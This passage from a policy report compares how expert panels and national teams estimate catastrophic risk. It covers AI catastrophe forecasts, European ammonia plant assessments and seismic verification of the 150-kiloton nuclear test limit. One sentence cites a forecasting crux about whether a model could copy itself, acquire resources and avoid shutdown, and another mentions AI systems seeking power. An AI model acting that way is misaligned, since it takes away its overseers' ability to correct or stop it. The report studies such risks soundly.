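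The expert's calibration score measures how well the answers fit that pattern. A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise do well by making every range very wide. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off.

The weighting rule can change the result a great deal. Suppose one expert puts a risk at 1 per cent and another at 20 per cent. Equal weights give a combined estimate of 10.5 per cent. If the first expert earns 90 per cent of the weight through test answers, the estimate is 2.9 per cent. If the second expert earns that share, it is 18.1 per cent. Weighting by test answers works best when the test questions resemble the real one, and finding such questions is a serious difficulty when the event has never happened.

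### Twenty-two forecasters who disagreed about AI

Forecasters of AI catastrophe have also tried to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement, which has long worked on AI risk.

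The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

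| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Very little of this movement came from persuasion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the growing attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. The two sides also understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

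The search for cruxes helped explain the disagreement but did little to resolve it. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Economic effects in the next few years and progress on many AI capabilities, both common subjects of public argument, mattered less.

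The two groups also wanted different evidence, so what settled one group's doubts would often not settle the other's. The concerned group found questions about research on making AI systems follow human intentions most useful. Sceptics wanted evidence of lethal new technologies, or of AI systems actually seeking power. Both groups, however, found it informative to ask whether people they respected would change their minds.

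Most of the remaining disagreement was about the longer term. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the concerned 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically important fields. When asked for the year in which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. When forecasts covered the next thousand years and counted outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being, the two groups were much closer, at 40 per cent for the concerned and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

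The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group reasoned from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Better procedure can do little about that difference, and here it mainly showed where these 22 people disagreed. In the earthquake studies, much of the gap came from how the teams handled uncertainty, so a better procedure could remove that part.

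### How much this matters for a ceiling

If the risk were spread evenly from 2023 to 2100, the sceptics' final forecast would be about 1 in 64,000 a year and the concerned group's about 1 in 350. The sceptics' forecast would fall within a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year, while the concerned group's would be nearly 30 times the ceiling. Both forecasts would exceed a ceiling of 1 in a million a year.

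The width of the range of estimates therefore matters less than whether the risk ceiling falls within it. One sceptic argued that a 1 per cent chance and a 25 per cent chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy. States might accept a strict ceiling without agreeing on the probability, as long as every serious estimate exceeds it. They would then have to agree on how to show that the risk had fallen below the ceiling, and they would again disagree about how to estimate it.

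Past forecasts do not settle who is right. In an earlier tournament, run from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, superforecasters and experts also disagreed sharply about AI and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later compared their accuracy on 38 short-term questions and found that the two groups did about equally well overall. Cooke's rule would still separate good individual forecasters from bad ones, but on this evidence it would give neither group a clear advantage. Accuracy on questions that resolve within three years may also be a poor guide to judgement about 2100.

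### What the 2026 panels were asked

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, about major harms from AI. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert saw a 62 per cent chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent.

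The panel also considered a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow case AI is a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best people in mental and physical work. The median expert's probability of the disaster happening by 2100 was 2 per cent with slow progress and 10 per cent with rapid progress. The probabilities of it happening by 2030 were 0.08 per cent and 1 per cent.

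Separating the two cases helps a common method because states that disagree about how fast AI will advance can still compare their views of the danger at a given speed. They would still have to agree on the probability of each case to get a single figure they can compare with a risk ceiling.

The MIT-led *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, as the smaller ransomware study had. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. For 18 of them, the average estimate of the probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10 per cent if organisations and governments continued their present practices. Even with cost-effective safety measures, the estimate stayed above 10 per cent for five risks and above 5 per cent for all 24.

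| Panel | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or near-permanent collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction or near-permanent collapse by 2100 | 20% |
| Institute's experts, 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
| Institute's experts, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% |
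| MIT experts, 2026 | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms, by 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |

A newspaper could report any of these figures as experts' estimate of AI catastrophe. They differ mostly because they cover different events. The institute's larger disaster would kill more than 800 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people. That is hundreds of times the million deaths in the MIT definition, which an event can also meet without killing anyone.

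The MIT figures also can't be added together. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85 per cent. But the list includes dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks as separate risks, and one attack could involve all three. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance would be 10 per cent. The published averages do not show how much they overlap. The averages are also means, whereas the institute reports medians.

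The MIT team argues that most risk rules would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is about 2 per cent a year, some 200 times Britain's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the yearly risk of death from a nuclear plant. The comparison supports the call for stronger safeguards, though "catastrophe" is defined less precisely than death from a nuclear plant. Many of the study's authors also served on the panel. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design but had no part in collecting or analysing the answers.

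### Whether the country matters

If states agreed on a common method, it would matter whether experts from different countries answer the same question differently. The MIT panel was broad enough to test this. It included researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing and from American and British universities, staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, and officials from national governments. But MIT's summary reports the results only for the panel as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project grouped people by their opinion of AI risk, so its results can't be used to test this either.

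A panel's estimate can depend heavily on who is invited. Suppose a new panel of 22 has 16 concerned members and 6 sceptics, and every member gives the final median of their own group. The panel's mean is about 15 per cent and its median 20 per cent. With 16 sceptics and 6 concerned members, the mean is about 5.5 per cent and the median 0.12 per cent. If one country's specialists leaned towards one side, that country could change the result by nominating more members. The median would shift more than the mean here, although it was the more stable measure in the earthquake studies.

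Panels that follow the earthquake guidelines avoid part of this problem by considering the views of the whole informed community, regardless of who is on the panel. That works when people broadly agree on who belongs to the community. For earthquakes, it includes geologists, seismologists and engineers. For AI catastrophe, it could include computer scientists, biologists, security officials, professional forecasters and people who have spent years studying extinction, and which of them to include is already part of the dispute.

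### A panel drawn from several states

States could still reduce the differences that come only from procedure. They could start by giving every expert the same description of the disaster. The US government already does something similar for terrorism insurance. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) cites an official exercise in which insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The instructions gave the street corner, the amount of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind, so every insurer was assessing the same event.

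Carpenter and colleagues propose extending this to AI, with one team writing detailed scenarios and a separate team estimating their probability and cost. Separating the teams matters because people who have spent months imagining a disaster may come to think it more likely. A joint panel could use writers from several countries and let each state add scenarios that the others ignored. But the proposal is a theoretical model, and even a long list of scenarios leaves out disasters that nobody has imagined.

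The members would then need to see the same evidence. Budnitz and colleagues use "informed community" to mean one whose members have the same data and the chance to discuss it. If an American panellist had seen a company's confidential test results and a Chinese panellist had not, they would be answering different questions, even if the wording were identical.

Government nominees may also find it hard to act as evaluators, since an official whose ministry has already declared a model safe is effectively a proponent. States could let each other reject nominees. They could also publish every estimate without names and give the facilitator's job to a small team from more than one country. The 1997 guidelines already provide for two or three people to share that job, because few individuals know both the science and the methods of elicitation. The team would still have to take joint responsibility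 for the final estimate, which could be difficult if its members answer to two governments.

The questions would have to separate an expert's own forecast from a prediction of what others will think. After the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced the standing panel, a critic found that the report had mishandled a question asking members to predict the panel's own later judgement, and the institute revised the report. A similar error in a treaty's official estimate would give any government that disliked the result a reason to reject it.

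The states could agree a rule for weighting the experts' answers before anyone responds. Short-term questions could test the panel members on the subject at hand, and some already exist. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected Americans to report between $25 billion and $31 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026, depending on the speed of AI progress, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. A Chinese expert might reasonably object to a test based on American police figures, so the questions would have to come from several countries.

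The panel might also do better to report a range. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance, for which a single probability is often the wrong tool. It gives the example of a die with a star on one side and three other sides that might also have stars, so the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. A panel split between sceptics and concerned members could publish its estimate in the same form. A ceiling on risk would then have to specify whether it applies to the lower or the upper figure.

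## One chemical plant assessed by teams from several countries

European safety researchers, like those behind the earthquake studies, wanted to know why competent teams reach different estimates, so they asked teams from several countries to assess the same chemical plant. They ran two such exercises on ammonia stores between 1988 and 2001. In the second, one team expected a particular accident about once in 270 years, and another about once in 7 million years.

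Ammonia is a toxic gas used to make fertiliser. Plants store it as a liquid, either chilled or under pressure, and if a tank or pipe breaks, the escaping gas can kill people downwind. Under the EU's Seveso directives, companies that hold dangerous substances must give the authorities a risk analysis. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) argue in *ASSURANCE* that Europe therefore has an interest in making these analyses as uniform as possible across countries.

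### Two exercises on ammonia

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised the first exercise, which ran from 1988 to 1990. Under the plan in the Centre's *1987 Programme Progress Report Industrial Hazards* (1988), each team would work alone from the documents for an ammonia store on an imaginary site. The team would list possible accidents, estimate how often each would happen and what harm it would do, and draw risk contours, which are lines on a map joining places where a resident faces the same yearly chance of death from an accident.

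Two of the teams planned to use the same software. According to CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, the consultancy Technica would run it once quickly with the default settings and once in detail, and the Dutch environment ministry would do its own quick run. Comparing the two quick runs would show the effect of changing the team, and comparing Technica's two runs would show the effect of changing the method.

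Eleven teams took part in the exercise. Markert and colleagues report that the final results differed very widely, but the organisers could not trace the reasons in enough detail. The second exercise, ASSURANCE, was meant to identify those reasons.

Denmark's Risø National Laboratory and the Joint Research Centre coordinated ASSURANCE, which ran from May 1998 to April 2001. Its seven teams came from France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland and Britain, which had two. They included a regulator, a university, a consultancy and several research institutes. The final report, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), identifies the teams only by number, so readers cannot tell which country produced which figure.

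The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten pressurised tanks for up to 100 tonnes each, a ship terminal, a pipeline and a station for trucks. Its owners wanted to stay anonymous, so the organisers invented the surroundings and the weather. They also put more people nearby than lived around the real plant, partly to make differences between the teams easier to see.

Every team received the same documents, joined a single two-day visit and saw the answers to everyone's questions. Where information was still missing, the teams adopted common assumptions. They then worked in three stages:

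1. Each team listed the possible accidents using its own method. At a workshop, the teams agreed on 11 reference accidents that all of them would assess.
2. Each team calculated the frequencies, consequences and overall risk in its own way.
3. After comparing the results, the organisers fixed more of the assumptions and the teams recalculated the frequencies.

Six teams estimated accident frequencies numerically. Team 6 instead counted the independent failures each accident would require, and treated accidents that required more failures as less likely.

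### What shrank when the teams shared assumptions

All the teams had found the most important accidents, so the choice of accidents explained little of the spread in their results. Differences in how they defined each accident explained much more. Two teams used nearly the same failure rate for the pipe that feeds the store, about one break a year for every 10 million metres. One team applied it to 50 metres of pipe and got 5 breaks per million years, while the other applied it to 966 metres and got 95.

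Lauridsen and colleagues traced this partly to the wording of the accident descriptions. The reference accidents came from team 6, whose method did not depend on pipe length, and the descriptions left the other teams to choose a length. The teams also disagreed about how often equipment was in use. For one pipe leading from the refrigerated tank, one team assumed 20 hours of use a year and others assumed use all year.

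For the third stage, the organisers fixed the length of every pipe at 10 metres and set common figures for hours of use, the number of deliveries and the number of tanks in service. The table shows the ratio of the highest to the lowest estimate of yearly frequency before and after this change.

| Accident | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Break in the 10-inch pipe from the refrigerated tank | 20,000 | 6 |
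| Break in a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Break in the 8-inch feed pipe | 42 | 26 |
| Ship's loading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's loading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Most of the pipe estimates moved much closer together. The remaining gaps came largely from failure-rate data, because the teams used different databases and sometimes took different numbers from the same one. They also disagreed about which causes of failure to count, such as external damage.

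Shared data would not have removed all the disagreement, as the estimates for the truck's loading arm show. Team 3 split the accident into four possible causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges wrongly. Published failure data covered only the first cause, so the team estimated the other three by judgement, and these made up most of its total. Without team 3, the highest estimate would have been only 40 times the lowest. But team 3 had thought hardest about how the accident could happen, so leaving out its estimate would have improved agreement without necessarily improving accuracy.

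Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that sharing assumptions reduced the spread to a factor of roughly 10 to 100 for everything except the truck's loading arm. But in their own figures, the spread for the ship's loading arm was still a factor of about 600, and the spread for the truck tank grew because team 5 raised its estimate more than 600-fold. The report does not explain this change.

The six teams that calculated frequencies agreed more closely on which accidents were more likely. In the first round, all six put the bursting truck tank among the least likely accidents, and four ranked the ship's loading arm as the most likely. Team 6, which did not calculate frequencies, put the truck tank among the most likely and the loading arm among the least. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute this reversal to Team 6's method, which counted barriers without accounting for how reliable each one was.

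### How far the gas would travel

The teams also estimated how far from the plant the gas would reach a concentration that kills about 1 per cent of people exposed for half an hour. In the least favourable weather, the estimates for a burst pressurised tank ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For a ruptured ship's tank they ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, mainly because the teams differed on how much liquid ammonia evaporates, rather than dissolves, when it spills on water. Their estimates of that share ran from 8 to 60 per cent, and the research they relied on did not settle the question.

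The teams' results also differed because they disagreed about what "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank meant. Some assumed that the whole contents escaped into the air at once, others that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one that 40 per cent of the roof failed. Their distances ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty in the exercise. The Joint Research Centre later published a common collection of scenarios, *Handbook of Scenarios for Assessing Major Chemical Accident Risks* (Gyenes, Wood and Struckl, 2017).

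Computer models of how the gas spreads were another source of differences between the teams' results, though all the teams used models of the same general type. The models treated ammonia droplets differently, and analysts had to judge whether a cloud was heavy enough to stay near the ground. Some teams also chose pessimistic values wherever they were unsure, which affected their results.

### Where to allow new houses

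These differences matter because governments use such calculations to decide what people may build near a plant. The Netherlands limits the yearly risk of death for someone who is always at a given spot to 1 in a million near new plants and 1 in 100,000 near existing ones. France instead bases its zones on how far from a plant the gas from a serious accident could cause death or lasting injury, without estimating how likely the accident is.

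The table applies both approaches to the ammonia plant. The first column of distances comes from treating each team's risk contour as a circle of the same area. The second is based on the burst pressurised tank, which Lauridsen and colleagues treat as the second-worst accident because knowledge about ammonia spilt on water was too unsettled.

| Team | Distance at which the yearly risk falls to 1 in a million | Distance at which a burst tank would kill 1 per cent |
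|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,325 m | 1,650 m |
| 2 | 925 m | 820 m |
| 3 | 1,676 m | 3,800 m |
| 4 | 820 m | 1,360 m |
| 5 | 1,150 m | 570 m |
| 7 | not comparable | 705 m |

Under the Dutch limit for new plants, three of the five teams' results would rule out a house planned 1,000 metres from the plant, and two would allow it. Under a rule based on the burst tank, the six teams split evenly. The results of Teams 4 and 5 would each allow the house under one rule and not the other. At the limit for existing plants, the contours were even further apart, at 125 to 1,310 metres.

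French-style zones therefore had the same problem, even though they leave out the frequencies, which varied most. A fixed distance for each type of plant would avoid it, because it needs no calculation. Some European authorities use such distances, but only for a first check on whether a building might be too close. But a well-protected plant gets the same distance as a badly protected one, so its owner gains nothing from making it safer.

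The teams did all agree on one verdict, that the plant exceeded another Dutch limit, on how often accidents may kill a given number of people. This limit is a line of the F–N type described earlier, F(N) ≤ 10⁻³/N². At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, it allows accidents that kill 10 people, and the teams' estimates at that frequency ranged from 20 to 2,000. The plant exceeded the limit mostly because the organisers had placed so many imaginary people nearby.

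In *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, a Lund University dissertation, Abrahamsson (2002) accepts that such analyses help engineers find the largest sources of risk and compare designs. But he argues that comparing the results with a fixed limit becomes "a fairly arbitrary exercise" without a discussion of the uncertainties. He calls for standard methods, with separate guidelines for each industry.

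### A reference model for AI

States could try the same thing with AI before comparing estimates for their own systems. Every national team would assess the same model, preferably one with public weights so that each team could run it on its own computers. Bank supervisors do something similar when they give banks a common test portfolio, and national AI institutes have already tested models together. A reference exercise would go further than those joint tests by having each team estimate harm from the results.

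A similar exercise for frontier AI would be worth running in two rounds, with both sets of results published. In the first round, each team would make its own assumptions, such as the number of attackers, the period covered and whether the developer's safeguards work. In the second, all the teams would use the same assumptions. If their estimates then converged, this would suggest that the earlier differences came from choices the states could settle in a common rulebook. Any large differences that remained would probably come from judgement, as with the truck's loading arm. Having two teams use the same method, as in the first ammonia exercise, would help to separate the effect of the team from that of the method.

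The spread would also show how large a difference between two states' estimates has to be to be meaningful. If national teams differ by a factor of 30 on the same model, a threefold difference between an American and a Chinese system is weak evidence about which is more dangerous. Each team's own margin of error would not be enough to settle this. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which the teams' own error ranges were much narrower than the differences between teams.

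Reporting every other system's risk as a multiple of the reference model's would work only if each team's estimates were too high or too low by a constant factor. The ammonia teams agreed better on the order of accidents than on their frequencies, but their estimates did not differ by constant factors. After they had shared their assumptions, team 3 estimated that the ship's loading arm accident was about 67,000 times as likely as a burst truck tank, while team 5 estimated that it was only 11 times as likely.

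Agreement on a reference model would not show that the teams were right, either. In the third stage of ASSURANCE, three teams gave the same frequency for a break in the feed pipe because they used nearly the same failure rate and the same 10-metre length of pipe. If that rate is wrong, so are all three estimates. Researchers cannot run a trial AI catastrophe to check their estimates, but they can check gas models against measured releases. Britain's Health and Safety Executive did so for ammonia and found that some predictions in one group of models matched the data well, but that the group as a whole differed by a factor of 10 to 100 in concentration (HSE, 2022).

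Another design would test how officials judge someone else's estimate, which matters if states are to accept each other's results. *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) describes a third European exercise, in which teams from national authorities in central and eastern Europe each reviewed one existing risk analysis of a Hungarian plant. The organisers altered some of the data, disguised the site, and gave every team the same software to present its results.

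States that did not want to share a real model could use a partly invented one. Carcassi, Hansen and colleagues did this with an imaginary hydrogen refuelling station near imaginary homes and a school. An invented AI system could come with a complete set of made-up test results, so no company would have to reveal its own. The exercise would show how teams turn evidence into a risk estimate, but not how well they test a model.

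The length of the exercise would be a bigger problem than secrecy. ASSURANCE took three years. An ammonia tank changes little in that time, but a frontier model could be several generations out of date. The states would need a much shorter exercise and would have to repeat it as the technology changed.

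## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

Unlike the teams that assessed the ammonia plant, the United States and the Soviet Union had a limit to enforce on each other. On 3 July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which barred underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017), the limit was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Each country had to judge from thousands of kilometres away whether the other was keeping to the limit.

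The number itself caused little trouble. *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev, 2007) describes how the two delegations drafted the treaty with a blank for the figure and left Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev to fill it in at their Moscow summit.

Measurement was much harder, partly because of how the treaty worked. Its protocol required each side to share geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions for each geologically distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The US Senate did not consent to ratification, partly because of doubts that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough. This held back the data that might have eased those doubts. Even if the Soviets had sent the data, the treaty gave the Americans no way to check the declared yields. In 1976 both governments said they would observe the limit anyway.

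### How seismologists estimate yield

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, and distant stations record them. The usual measure of their strength, the body-wave magnitude, is

magnitude = log(A/T) + B

where A is the size of the ground movement in nanometres, T is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and B corrects for the station's distance. The logarithm is to base 10, so a signal one unit higher is ten times as large.

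To turn magnitude into yield, seismologists fit a formula to explosions whose yield they already know. The Americans knew the yields of their own tests, mostly in Nevada, and of some French tests in the Sahara, but the Soviets had announced very few. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, explained in its 1988 report *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* that this was a problem because the same explosion gives a stronger signal at the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, than in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the old, cold rock under Semipalatinsk transmits them well.

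Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote a formula for each site, with Y as the yield in kilotons:

Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so a lawful 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan gives a magnitude of 6.08. The same explosion in Nevada would give 5.68. An analyst who put the Soviet magnitude into the Nevada formula would calculate (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, which is the logarithm of about 465. This would make it appear that the Soviet Union had tested a 465-kiloton device, about three times the limit.

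The remedy is to subtract a correction, known as the bias, from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula. The table shows the yield an analyst would then estimate for that lawful test, to the nearest 5 kilotons.

| Correction subtracted | Estimated yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | 465 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 265 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 170 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 150 kilotons |
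| 0.45 | 130 kilotons |

Changing the correction by a tenth of a unit changes the estimate by roughly a third. These formulas come from published research, not the official American method, whose constants were classified. The Kazakhstan formula dates from 1992, after the dispute had ended.

The two countries had already disagreed about the right formula for this kind of conversion during negotiations for a complete test ban, which began in 1958. *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter in a NATO series volume on monitoring test bans, lists that disagreement as one reason they abandoned the talks. In 1960 the Soviet delegation said that a 660-ton chemical explosion had produced the same signal as a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion would in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter would not believe this without confirming details. Khalturin and colleagues say the claim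 makes sense now that seismologists know how much the sites differ.

### A correction that both sides called political

*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) reports that studies inside the Defense Department had demonstrated the difference between the sites by the early 1970s, but that the government did not accept it until 1977. The government then chose a correction of 0.2, although the evidence at the time pointed to at least 0.40. Jack Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, had done some of the early studies, so he was defending his own work.

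Critics of the treaty thought even 0.2 was too generous. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid challenging Moscow, and that the correction made tests of around 300 kilotons appear to comply with the limit. Like the discount rate in the carbon dispute, the correction let officials change the verdict on compliance without new evidence about the explosions.

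In a March 1987 report to Congress, the Reagan administration described a number of Soviet tests as a "likely violation" of the treaty. Critics of Soviet compliance had two main grounds for suspicion. Some Soviet signals were much larger than those of 150-kiloton American tests, and the largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan had grown markedly about two years after the limit took effect. The Office of Technology Assessment reported other explanations for the growth. The Soviets might have moved their larger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, their Arctic site, and the Kazakhstan site had shown a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty.

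The scientific evidence favoured a larger correction. Surface waves travel along the Earth's crust and largely miss the hot rock under Nevada, so seismologists could use them to estimate Soviet yields without a correction. Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University did this in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984) and confirmed a large bias. Evernden and Marsh separately estimated a bias of about 0.45 for Kazakhstan from the travel times of body waves, which move more slowly through hot rock.

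They also tried a check that did not involve earthquakes. US intelligence agencies believed that Soviet warheads deployed in the mid-1970s had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. With a correction of 0.2, the estimated yields of five large tests at Novaya Zemlya before the limit took effect were 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known Soviet warhead. With 0.35, the estimates were 400 to 500 kilotons. This supports the larger correction, provided the intelligence estimates were right and the Soviets had tested the warheads at full power.

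Some doubt remained because, even with the correction Evernden and Marsh preferred, the five largest explosions in Kazakhstan averaged about 175 kilotons. They suspected small errors in the formula or differences in the rock, and noted that testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150 would give a weapons designer no technical advantage. Sykes and colleagues, using a smaller correction of 0.35, got an average of about 153 kilotons for the six largest explosions between 1979 and 1984, or 150 when they included surface waves. A smaller correction should have given higher yields, so the calculations must have differed in other ways too.

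American practice gradually moved towards the scientists' position. Government panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and officials raised it several times in the decade before 1988, setting its size by averaging different researchers' estimates. A value between 0.30 and 0.40 won wide acceptance only after the seismologist Otto Nuttli published work in 1986 on Lg, another type of seismic wave that is insensitive to the rock beneath a test site.

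### Why some lawful tests look too large

Even with the right correction, individual tests remained hard to judge. US officials commonly described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning the true yield would lie between half and double the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 150-kiloton test would produce an estimate of 200 kilotons or more about one time in five.

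The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, depending on the method used. The same method put about as many American tests above the limit. This did not mean either country had cheated, because about half of all tests exactly at the limit would measure slightly above it. The agency therefore recommended judging the whole pattern of tests. Statistical studies, including work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that pattern consistent with Soviet compliance.

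Averaging many tests reduces random error. If ten tests were all at 150 kilotons and their errors were independent, the average estimate would probably fall between about 120 and 187 kilotons, and ten tests at 200 would stand out. A country planning to cheat could not exploit random error, since it would not know in advance whether a test's yield would be overestimated or underestimated. But a wrong correction shifts every estimate in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it.

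The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that combining measurements of several kinds of seismic wave would reduce the uncertainty in yield estimates at the Soviet site from a factor of two to about 1.5 or 1.6. Calibrating those estimates by measuring an explosion of known yield at the site would reduce it to 1.3, the level in Nevada.

### Each side measures the other's explosion

The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around the Kazakhstan site. In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists recorded three chemical explosions of 9 to 20 tons in the region. The explosions were tiny compared with the nuclear tests in dispute, but they gave outsiders their first direct data on how seismic waves travel there.

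The governments could not agree on how to measure yields. The Americans wanted to use CORRTEX, which measures an explosion from close by. Workers drill a second hole beside the one holding the weapon and lower an electrical cable into it, within about 10 or 15 yards of the blast, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how fast it shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so analysts can calculate the yield if they know the properties of the rock. The Soviets preferred seismic measurement, which did not require foreigners to be present at every test.

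In September 1987 the two foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed in principle to run an experiment but could not agree on the method. They settled the method that December. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that each side could measure one or two explosions of between 100 and 150 kilotons at the other's site, and that delegations would visit both sites in January to plan the work. The governments signed the detailed agreement for the Joint Verification Experiment in May 1988.

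Both teams would bring their own equipment to each explosion so that they could compare their methods on the same blast. The Americans flew theirs to Kazakhstan in military transport aircraft, and the Soviets invited them to drill a measuring hole with their own rig. On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists in Nevada measured an American test called Kearsarge. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* put the test's cost at $25 million and quoted an official saying that its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitors. On 14 September, the Americans measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk.

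The results agreed with the seismologists' earlier estimates of the bias. According to the NATO volume's account, written in the 1990s, neither government had yet published the yields, so outsiders knew only that each explosion had to be between 100 and 150 kilotons. In the Nevada formula, that range covers about 0.14 units of magnitude. Independent scientists could therefore rule out a correction of zero, but they could not determine from the experiment alone whether 0.35 or 0.45 was closer. Published formulas still differ a little. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* gives 4.48 + 0.79 log Y for the Kazakhstan site, so a signal of 6.08 would correspond to about 105 kilotons, although some of the difference between formulas may come from how the researchers computed the magnitudes.

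### The 1990 protocol

The experiment allowed negotiators to replace the treaty's original protocol in June 1990. The new protocol let each country use both methods on the other's tests of 50 kilotons or more, measuring the shock wave on site and recording the seismic waves at three stations on the testing country's territory. The American stations were in Oklahoma, South Dakota and Washington State, and the Soviet ones were at Arti, Novosibirsk and Obninsk. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the protocol also provided for on-site inspection of tests above 35 kilotons and for sharing geological data.

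Lg waves recorded at the named stations would show reliably how much larger one test was than another, and a few on-site measurements would convert those relative sizes into kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment had gone further and argued that once on-site measurements had calibrated a site, the two countries could rely on seismic estimates alone, because these would be just as accurate.

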